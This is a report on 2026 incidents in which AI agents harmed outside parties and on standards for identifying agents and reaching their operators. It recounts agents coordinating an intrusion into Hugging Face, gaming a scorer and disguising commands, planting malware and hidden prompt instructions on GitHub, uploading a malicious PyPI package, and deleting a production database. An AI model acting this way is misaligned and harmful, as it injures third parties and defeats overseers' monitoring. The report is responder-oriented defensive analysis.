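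The intrusion involved at least three other companies. The agents used one company's customer as a base, stored files in an account with a second company and exploited software made by a third.

| Company | Its part in the intrusion | What OpenAI told it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Modal | Hosted a customer's program that agents took over | OpenAI gives no date |
| Organization 1 | Hosted a user's account where agents stored files | OpenAI gives no date |
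| JFrog | Made the package server software | One flaw on 6 July, and others by 28 July |

Modal rents out computing power for AI work. One of its customers had put a program online that would run code for anyone, without a password. OpenAI's agents took control of the customer's container, the isolated space in which the program ran, and used it as a base from 9 July. Modal said that its platform and isolation were not breached and that no other customer's work was affected. It recommends requiring a login for anything open to the internet and restricting what those services can connect to.

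Reuters was the first to report Modal's involvement, according to Fortune (2026), which noted that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had named the company in their latest accounts. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed it on 28 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). That was 19 days after the agents first used the container. Modal may have learned of its involvement privately before then, but it did not say in its statement when or from whom.

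The customer's identity is even less clear. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the program was connected to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym, and Modal declined to comment. According to Dubach, Hugging Face corrected its own account on 30 July, saying that ExploitGym's maintainers had not been involved and that an unknown third party had set up the program and labelled it CyberGym. Responders who relied on the label would have called the wrong people. Modal could presumably identify the account holder from its records, which is one reason to call the hosting provider first.

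**Organization 1** stores software files for its users. The agents found one user's leaked login details in a public archive and used the account from 9 to 13 July to store stolen credentials and files for the attack. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service beyond that account. After the 19 July alert, it began what it calls a controlled process to preserve the public files and remove them.

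OpenAI has not published the company's name. This protects a business that may have done nothing wrong, but the service's other users cannot tell whether they should check their accounts. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used four accounts on four services during the intrusion, and a few more in other tests. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly.

**JFrog** makes Artifactory, the software on the package server. OpenAI ran its own copy, so JFrog could only repair the product and could not see the agents or switch anything off. OpenAI reported the first flaw on 6 July, the day after finding the server compromised. The agents then used different flaws to get out again, and OpenAI reported those too.

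JFrog published its account, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), on 27 July. ToolsLib (2026), relaying a report by BleepingComputer, notes that JFrog released fixes for both its cloud customers and those running their own copies. The update for self-hosted copies fixed eight flaws that OpenAI was credited with finding. Some of them could be combined into a critical attack if a customer allowed access without a login, which is off by default.

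Among the affected companies whose notice dates are known, JFrog was notified first, two weeks before Hugging Face. Security researchers have long had a routine for telling a software maker about a flaw, and OpenAI followed it within a day. No similar routine existed for telling an unknown number of outside parties that one's agents might be in their systems. OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face when it sent the 6 July notice, because it did not yet know that its agents would go there.

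### What METR and Redwood Research found

Hugging Face had described its intruder as an autonomous agent system. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server. About 700 of them took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at its height joined in quickly. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they also referred to helping the other agents.

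The intruder was hard to shut out partly because it used so many agents. If a Hugging Face responder had blocked one, hundreds of others would still have had the same stolen credentials and instructions, and no single agent was essential to the attack.

Wijk and colleagues also revised the motive after reading the agents' reasoning from the days of the attack. They concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had originally reported that its models wanted the test's solutions. The revised account is probably closer to the truth because it draws on the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face could see only which files the agents had opened, and these included solution files, so theft of the answers was a reasonable guess for it to make.

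The researchers also found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, for example by making a different command appear in the record. The cases were small, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators, but responders might later request this kind of evidence from an operator. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, though the two accounts may refer to different sets of logs. Even so, an operator's record of its agent's actions is safer to rely on when someone can compare it with logs from the systems the agent touched, as Hugging Face could.

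### What the inquiries left out

The independent inquiry had narrow terms. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, according to the full version of their report. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and provided a more complete set of transcripts only on 15 and 16 August, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the researchers stated that they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

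OpenAI's response was outside their scope, so they did not examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June or why the company noticed the break-in only a week after it ended. CrowdStrike, a security company working for OpenAI, helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI wrote the account of its own conduct. In that account, it conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

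On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published it on 26 August, 44 days after Hugging Face contained the intrusion. Hugging Face had published its own technical timeline 14 days after containment.

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) criticised OpenAI for leaving out the instructions it had given the agents. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. The instructions would help other developers judge whether their own tests could lead to a similar attack. The name of Organization 1 and the dates on which OpenAI warned each company are also missing, and these would be more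 useful to third-party responders.

METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. After the East Palestine derailment, the NTSB could examine what the railroad knew and whom it had failed to tell, but Wijk and colleagues had to leave such questions to OpenAI.

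## Four incidents that platforms and hosts had to handle

Hugging Face had a security team, thousands of logged actions to study and, eventually, a company that admitted the agents were its own. The outsiders who handled four other incidents in 2026 mostly had fewer resources and less information. They included a student reading a stranger's code, the registry that distributes most Python software, a cloud host, and the volunteers who maintain a charting library.

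### The UK AI Security Institute's agents on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they could carry out cyberattacks. From 25 to 28 July 2026, some of the agents it was testing targeted real people and organisations, although their task was to break into a simulated company network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. To measure the models' full abilities, the Institute had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access, so they reached real targets without having to escape.

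The most serious run lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent mistook an unrelated developer's project on GitHub for part of the exercise. It proposed a code change that fixed a real bug but also contained hidden malware, and used a second account to vouch for the change. If the maintainer had accepted the change, anyone who later downloaded the software could have received the malware.

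Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, seems to have noticed before the Institute did. He warned publicly that the code contained malware. The agent denied it, altered the code and argued back through both of its accounts, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI agent, and the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He resolved his doubt by running the code in an isolated environment and examining it with Claude's help. Hosted Claude models had refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs earlier that month, but examining one suspicious code change looks much more like ordinary programming work.

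Testing the code was risky. When a wary user tried it in an isolated environment, the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to the Institute's diagram of the attack, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). On an everyday laptop, the same test could have exposed the user's passwords.

The maintainer kept the malware out of his project by closing the request, which he could do without anyone's permission or help. But the agent had also sent targeted emails to him and another developer, some with malicious downloads, and had planted hidden instructions for his AI coding assistant in another of his projects. He could reject each attempt as he found it, but he had no way to switch off the agent.

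GitHub suspended an account that had created several malicious repositories. An agent then appealed to get the account back, so GitHub must have acted before the Institute ended the test. The suspension had a limited effect because the agents shared accounts. One agent had left public messages on GitHub telling others on the same exercise how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found the messages and followed them without any human arranging it.

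The Institute learned of all this on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off access to four models across the organisation. OpenAI had taken five and a half hours to get from its alert to the start of its shutdown. But the Institute's agents had already been acting against outsiders for three days before the alert, because the Institute had no monitoring designed to watch tests as they ran. It is now adding this monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

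The clean-up needed both organisations because the Institute could list the agents' accounts and posts from its transcripts of their activity, and GitHub could remove them. The Institute notified GitHub before it disclosed the incident on 4 August. The two then removed the material the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users the agents had dealt with. SC Media reports that the Institute also contacted Demir, the maintainer and both AI developers. GitHub could not remove emails already in people's inboxes, so their recipients depended on the Institute's warning.

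The Institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it conceded that several cases had come close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on people being vigilant.

### Whether an outsider can talk an agent out of an attack

Demir publicly told the agent that it was spreading malware, but it carried on. A later investigation by the Institute, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), suggests that better arguments would not have helped much. The researchers recreated the incident in a simulation without internet access. They restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work that it used as its memory. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet.

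After about four edits, the model usually acknowledged, if the researchers asked it directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone, but it attacked anyway. With 16 edits, it continued in every sample. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still went ahead in 3 of 25 of those samples.

Five of the other six models tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. Its better record may come partly from recognising that it was being evaluated, which generally leads models not to attack. Simulations can also overstate how often a model would attack real people, because a model that correctly suspects its victims are imaginary has less reason to hold back.

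If an agent replies to a responder and agrees that its behaviour is harmful, the responder should not take that as a sign that the agent will stop. A stranger's comment probably influences an agent less than a notice in its own memory does.

### Companies that did not know Claude had been there

After OpenAI's public admission on 21 July, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July, it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed them on 30 July.

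Irregular, a company that builds security tests, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic tried to notify the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so credentials and data had been exposed for about three months before anyone tried to warn the owners. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic (2026)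 reported in a September assessment that the model had also deleted records.

These companies might have been able to shut the agents out by changing passwords or closing a service to the internet, but they did not know there was an intruder. By the time they heard about the intrusions, the test runs had long since ended, but they still had to replace the stolen credentials and check for damage.

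### An hour on the package registry

In another of the three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install their software. The model repeatedly claimed, and may have believed, that the registry was part of the simulation.

PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. PyPI did not need a request from Anthropic or the uploader's identity. Probably only automatic screening could have worked so quickly, since Anthropic did not find the incident until it reviewed its records in July.

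But 15 systems had installed and run the package in that hour. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner leaked some of the company's credentials, and the agent used them to get into a database. Those credentials still worked after the package was deleted from the registry, and only the company could revoke them.

Anthropic later gave PyPI's staff technical details that could help them recognise traces of the incident. Anthropic's July post describes contacting PyPI and the three organisations whose systems the models had broken into, but does not mention the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had notified all affected parties.

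### The incident Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic's July review relied on an AI agent to search 141,006 test runs, and it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic's staff found these transcripts in August while preparing records for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. The owners of those systems had gone about seven months without a warning.

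Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The company also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, since the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it called the behaviour misaligned and regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

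One of the models, an unreleased research model, broke into a company's application but ended the attack by itself after identifying the target as real. In most of the re-runs it continued the attack, so the company may have been lucky.

Operators' monitoring may also miss such incidents. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old transcripts, those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic has since set security requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

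Meta and Google have had similar incidents, and both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### PocketOS and its hosting provider

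When a coding agent deleted the PocketOS database on 24 April 2026, the hosting provider, Railway, knew whose account the command had come from. But the agent's token was valid, so Railway could help only after the deletion.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. *Empty Pockets*, an article on the software-blunder site The Daily WTF, quotes Crane as writing that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete stored data, and that he would never have kept it there if he had known. The Daily WTF criticized Railway for issuing such a powerful token and PocketOS for leaving it unsecured.

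The command also destroyed the backups that Railway kept with the database. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that car-rental firms used his software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and that some could not operate without it. Particle News reported in *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy, so recent bookings and customer sign-ups were missing over a weekend.

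PocketOS could stop its agent and revoke the token, but neither step would restore the data. Railway could restore it because it held separate disaster backups at another site. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), from the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

Crane may have spent much of that time getting the right person's attention. His complaint on X drew millions of views. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of joining the discussion. If that timing is right, a staffed emergency line with access to the disaster backups could have saved PocketOS most of a day. A customer whose post drew less attention might have waited longer.

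Railway then made data deleted by a program's direct command recoverable for 48 hours, as data deleted through its website had always been. "All deletes now soft delete for 48 hours," Railway announced, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. In a soft delete, the host hides the data but keeps it for a while. daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a summary of Railway's blog post, adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too and is improving how customers choose what a token may do. Railway also offers AI agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens.

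The delay is the most useful of these changes for responders because it works equally well whatever the cause, whether a confused agent, a hijacked one or a tired employee. But forty-eight hours may be too short for some customers. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday, and its customers noticed quickly because they rent out cars at weekends. An office that closed on Friday afternoon and opened on Monday morning would have missed the deadline by most of a day.

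Customers were not entirely reassured. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked about the company's plans and learned of the two-day grace period. Another user had added an extra backup after reading Crane's post, and one still wanted tokens with narrower permissions. The grace period only makes a deletion reversible, whereas a narrower token would have prevented this one.

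### The matplotlib volunteers and an anonymous operator

Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom MJ Rathbun attacked in February 2026, could tell from the start that he was dealing with an AI agent. The code was plainly AI-generated, and Willison noticed that the account's profile was full of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a running joke among users of the agent software OpenClaw. Shambaugh still could not tell from this whose agent it was. Demir had no such clues that he was dealing with agents when he argued with the accounts in July.

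A software engineer closed an AI agent's code change request because matplotlib had reserved that task for human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

The volunteers controlled their own project, so they could reject the agent's code and refuse to deal with the agent, but they could not remove the post from the agent's own website. A link in Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's write-up shows that the site used GitHub's free web hosting and that the post was dated 11 February. GitHub therefore hosted the agent's account, its rejected code and the post, and could technically have taken down all three without learning who the operator was. To remove the post, it would have had to decide whether an insulting blog post broke its rules, which is harder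 than judging whether a repository contains malware.

GitHub had evidently not removed the account by around 21 February, when Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) quoted a notice on its profile that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely". The operator had decided to shut the agent down, and deleted the virtual machine and rented server it ran on. The hosting company could have switched off the server at any time, but nobody outside knew which company that was.

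Shambaugh writes in The Shamblog that the operator, who had by then contacted him anonymously, described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had run it on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak their personal data. This separation is sensible security practice for anyone trying out an agent, but it also meant that the agent's accounts held little that could be used to trace its owner.

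Switching the agent off did not undo the harm to Shambaugh's reputation, and deleting the machine probably destroyed the logs that could have shown who decided on the attack. The story had also spread to the technology site Ars Technica, which published an article with quotations he had never given. Shambaugh explains on The Shamblog that the site blocks AI tools, and he suspected that a chatbot had made up the quotations when it could not open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them.

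Shambaugh also worried about later readers. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he expected that a person who found the post by searching his name would probably be confused but would ask him or look into it. He was less sure what another AI agent would do with it. Taking down the original post would not remove copies or summaries elsewhere, so he would have to correct those one by one.

### How easily outsiders could find the operator

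| Incident | What outsiders had to go on | How they learned who the operator was | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A customer's account and token | Railway already knew | No delay |
| UK Institute | Fake accounts and disguised connections | The Institute told them | Up to ten days from the first actions to public disclosure |
| Anthropic | Traces in logs that nobody had found suspicious | Anthropic told them | About three months for incidents in April, seven for the one in January |
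| matplotlib | An account that was openly an AI agent's | The operator made contact but stayed anonymous | The name never became public |

No outsider traced an unknown operator in any of these cases. Railway knew its customer because PocketOS had signed up under its own name. The Institute and Anthropic identified themselves after checking their own records, and MJ Rathbun's operator chose to write to Shambaugh. GitHub's experience with the Institute was much better than Shambaugh's with the anonymous operator, mainly because the Institute discovered the problem, had complete transcripts and was willing to admit what had happened.

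Outsiders limited the damage without knowing whom they were dealing with. The maintainer closed the malicious request, GitHub suspended an account, and PyPI deleted a package within about an hour. Each could act because they controlled the service involved and could check for themselves that a rule had been broken.

The platforms and hosts needed the operators to tell them the rest. Only the Institute could say which other accounts its agents had opened, and two companies learned only from Anthropic's records that anyone had been in their systems. Both operators had strong reasons to come forward, because each was a public body or a company whose work depends on trust. Someone who had rented a server under a false name and deliberately sent an agent to attack people would have no such reason, and the platforms would have had to rely on what they could see themselves.

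## Identifying an unknown agent and reaching whoever runs it

A responder facing an unknown agent can see at most five things: the network address it connects from, the account it uses, the credential it presents, the name its software declares and, occasionally, a cryptographic signature. Each of these can be missing, shared or forged.

### What the clues are worth

A network address identifies whoever holds that block of addresses, which is usually a cloud company rather than the customer renting the machine. Cloud companies also share addresses among customers and reassign them, so a list of trusted addresses is out of date within a week, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). An agent may also be working from a stranger's machine. The first actions Hugging Face recovered took place in a Modal customer's container, so the address would have led to another victim.

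An account shows who signed up, if they gave their real name. The UK AI Security Institute's agents used fake accounts on GitHub. Many other agents use their owner's real account, because the owner has given them the password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent identity, warns that a company may then struggle to tell the agent from the human customer.

A credential doesn't prove who runs an agent. NIST points out that ordinary keys and tokens work for anyone who holds them, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The service that issued a token can look up which customer received it, but if the token was stolen, that customer is the victim of the theft and not the person running the agent.

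Web requests also normally carry a line of text, the User-Agent, that names the software sending them, but anyone can copy another program's line. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that even an honest agent may give a browser's name, because some pages display properly only when the User-Agent names certain browsers.

### How a signed request works

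Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, are drafting a replacement for the declared name at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The scheme, Web Bot Auth, works like this:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign at least the name of the site it is contacting, with a start and an expiry time. It attaches the signature and the address of the public key.
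3. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later requests.
4. The site can then log, limit or block everything signed under that address.

A valid signature proves that someone holding the provider's key signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The scheme is for honest programs that want sites to recognise them, so it does not stop a provider from abandoning one address and setting up another.

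Signatures can also be stolen. If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for other requests to that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute. A stolen private key is worse, because the draft has no way to revoke one. The provider can only remove the public key from its list and wait for each site to refresh its copy, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

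Only some agent requests are signed. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, while Google signs only some and tells sites to treat signatures as a supplement to older checks. Amazon signs browser traffic from its agent service with a single key, so the signature identifies Amazon but not the customer. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to add customer keys. It also reports that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, and that few were signed by the end of the month.

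None of this would have identified the agents at Hugging Face. OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT product, but it was running these agents outside that product, in a hacking test, and they reached Hugging Face through other companies' machines.

### An identifier for each running agent

Such signatures identify a provider, but a responder often needs to single out one agent among the thousands that a provider runs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that outsiders could consult. One aim was to make clear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

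The follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), compares these identifiers to the process numbers that an operating system uses to monitor and restrict one program without stopping the rest. An identifier could also carry a description of the system or its safety certificates. The paper suggests that services meant only for agents could refuse any agent without an identifier. This would be harder for services that also deal with ordinary software, because most programs have no identifier. The paper also acknowledges that identifiers can be stolen.

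In the May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies say each agent should have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They recommend that an organisation keep a registry of its agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it. They warn that attackers can steal keys that an organisation never changes or shares among several agents, then act under a trusted name without raising alarms.

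A registry like this would help the operator most. With an up-to-date list, OpenAI might have found the last running copy of its research model's family before 29 July. An outsider would benefit only if the operator let them look up an identifier or looked it up for them.

Identification is harder when an agent creates sub-agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that standards writers have not always distinguished a piece of software from a particular running instance of it, and asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent. To contain one, responders probably need to know which agent started it and who can stop them both.

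### What NIST and the IETF had delivered by late 2026

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked industry which details an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last for one task or longer, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November, NIST was still planning the project. It had put a summary of the comments and an online resource hub on the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was still inviting feedback there on what the project should produce.

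The IETF's group on Web Bot Auth adopted the signing draft on 1 September 2026, more than a year after Cloudflare had started using the method. It is still a working draft and will expire in March 2027 unless someone renews it. A companion proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a public card with details about each signing service. The card takes its fields from an existing list, which includes a field for contacts, typically email addresses. This is the closest that current web standards come to providing a contact for responders, but email sent to the listed address may go unread.

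Another proposal, the IETF's draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (May 2026), is meant to let investigators reconstruct the whole chain from a user's request to an agent's action after an incident, including every delegation. The IETF declined the first request for a session on the subject in July, according to the history in Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), but held one at its November meeting in San Francisco.

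### Privacy, cost and agents that carry no identifier

An identifier that helps a responder trace an agent could also help a shop or data broker track the agent's user. In Flanagan's example, a person tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer knowing. If several services could link the agent's requests, they could learn about the condition and the job search even without the user's name.

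Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, and against long-lived unique identifiers unless they are strictly necessary. Chan's proposal to give each instance an identifier could still fit this advice if the identifier expired with the task and the operator kept a private record of whose task it was. A responder would give the operator the identifier and ask it to stop the agent, without learning the user's name.

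Cloudflare already offers something similar. Its customers can use a hashed user ID (a scrambled code that stands for a user) to act against one abusive user of a shared agent without blocking everyone else on the service (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare is also forming a coalition to take such ideas to standards bodies but has not named the members.

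The objection about cost is partly that checking signatures takes processor time and fetching a new key delays the first request. Both effects are small for a site behind a company like Cloudflare, which can fetch a key once for many customers. It is harder to settle who pays for tracing and support when something goes wrong. Cloudflare argues that websites now bear nearly all the costs that agents create, from disputed purchases to abused passwords. It sells services to those websites, so it has a commercial interest in saying so, but the PocketOS and PyPI cases fit its claim fairly well.

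No scheme can make a malicious or careless operator take part. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator probably would not have registered the agent. A site can't treat every unsigned request as suspect, because most web requests are unsigned and, as Meunier and Major stress, a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends placing safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a safeguard of this kind. These measures protect a service from an anonymous agent, but its staff still won't know whom to call.

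### Existing contact routes

The registries that assign network addresses usually list an abuse contact for each block. Complaints sent there go to the holder of the addresses, which can look up its customer and switch off the customer's machine. Abuse desks mostly deal with spam and scams, so a report that an AI agent is moving through a company's servers may wait in the same queue.

Many companies also publish a file called security.txt at a standard place on their website to help researchers report flaws in their products. The IETF's 2022 specification requires the file to include a contact and an expiry date. Someone could use that contact to report that the company's agent is attacking them, but the staff who answer may have no power to stop a test.

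National response teams can pass a warning to a company that the victim does not know how to reach, or to their counterparts abroad, but they still need a clue to the operator's identity. The Australian Signals Directorate, for example, takes incident reports on 1300 CYBER1 (1300 292 371).

Most of all, responders lack a 24-hour line to the AI developer, answered by someone who can stop an agent. No responder in the 2026 incidents is on record as having used such a line, if any developer runs one for outsiders. Almost always, the operator contacted the people its agents had affected. By comparison, robotaxi companies in California must answer firefighters within 30 seconds.

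### Who collects and circulates reports

A responder who doesn't know the operator could still benefit from hearing that someone else had just encountered the same agent. Other industries have information sharing and analysis centres, in which members warn one another about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre for AI, but no such AI centre appears to have played a part in any of the 2026 incidents described here.

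The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI companies, has a mechanism for sharing information about threats from advanced AI. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them are separate jobs that people often confuse. The Forum does the first. A small hosting provider or a volunteer maintainer would hear of a threat only if someone passed the warning on.

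The public databases mostly serve people who study incidents afterwards:

- The AI Incident Database encourages people to submit anything that might qualify. Its editors then accept or reject reports under rules that they revise as new kinds of case arrive.
- Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, which a security vendor runs, requires at least one source that its staff have retrieved and a word-for-word quotation confirming the report. It classifies each case by such things as how the incident began and whether anyone was harmed, then gives it a permanent number.
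- The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, according to Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. They include deleted databases, intrusions, unauthorised payments and agents that interfered with shutdown controls.

Developers have found far more than thirty incidents in their own records. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other developers, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. The two figures count different things, since a developer can log every small breach of its rules, while a public database includes only published cases. At the NIST workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University criticised incident records for relying on second-hand accounts. She recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure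 and a confidential way to submit reports.

Checking sources makes a registry more reliable but slower. A registry that requires a retrievable source can't easily warn anyone about an intrusion that only the victim has seen. In July, the fastest useful warning was Hugging Face's public notice, which came three days after containment.

### A one-page response sheet

A response sheet for agents could use six headings in a fixed order, as ISO 17840 does for vehicles. The operator would complete it before starting the agent, and the developer would supply the entries about the model. Some entries can be public, but others should go only to a responder handling a real incident.

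| Heading | Public part | Restricted part |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Operator, developer, product name, and the address of its signing keys | Identifiers of running agents; names of the servers and storage accounts they use |
| Contact | A telephone number that someone answers at all hours | The person on duty with authority to stop the agent |
| Systems it can reach | Types of outside service it may use | Each service and account, and what the agent has permission to do there |
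| Ways to stop it | Steps outsiders can take on their own systems | The operator's shutdown steps, and any jobs they would leave half finished |
| Residual access | What to look for: tokens, copies, scheduled jobs, sub-agents | A fingerprint of each credential, never the credential itself |
| Evidence to keep | Logs and files to copy before deleting anything | Where the operator keeps instructions, model replies and tool records, and for how long |

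The third row lists permissions because an agent's reach depends more on them than on where it runs. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity similarly argued at the NIST workshop that responders have to contain an agent by restricting what it is authorised to do rather than by isolating sections of the network. He also warned that investigations fail unless someone has recorded, before the incident, what is needed to reproduce the agent's behaviour. For the last row, that means at least the model version, settings and instructions.

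A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a credential. Two companies can compare fingerprints to see whether they hold the same credential without sending it to each other.

This is how OpenAI's side of the sheet would have looked on 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut the agents off:

| Heading | What OpenAI could have supplied on 13 July | What nobody yet knew |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agents in a hacking test, ExploitGym, running on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol without customer safeguards | That these agents were Hugging Face's intruder |
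| Contact | The responders who had handled the alerts of 27 June and 5 July | That the two companies needed to talk |
| Systems it can reach | The internal package server, which agents had already used to reach other systems and the internet | The full list of outside accounts the agents had used |
| Ways to stop it | End the test runs, block new ones and take the package server offline | That related models would also need shutting down, including a copy that OpenAI found only on 29 July |
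| Residual access | Messages and files that agents had left on the package server | That agents had that day stolen the means to create administrator accounts and left a copy for others to find |
| Evidence to keep | Transcripts of the agents' reasoning and commands, and the server's logs | That about 700 agents had taken part, and that some had disguised their commands |

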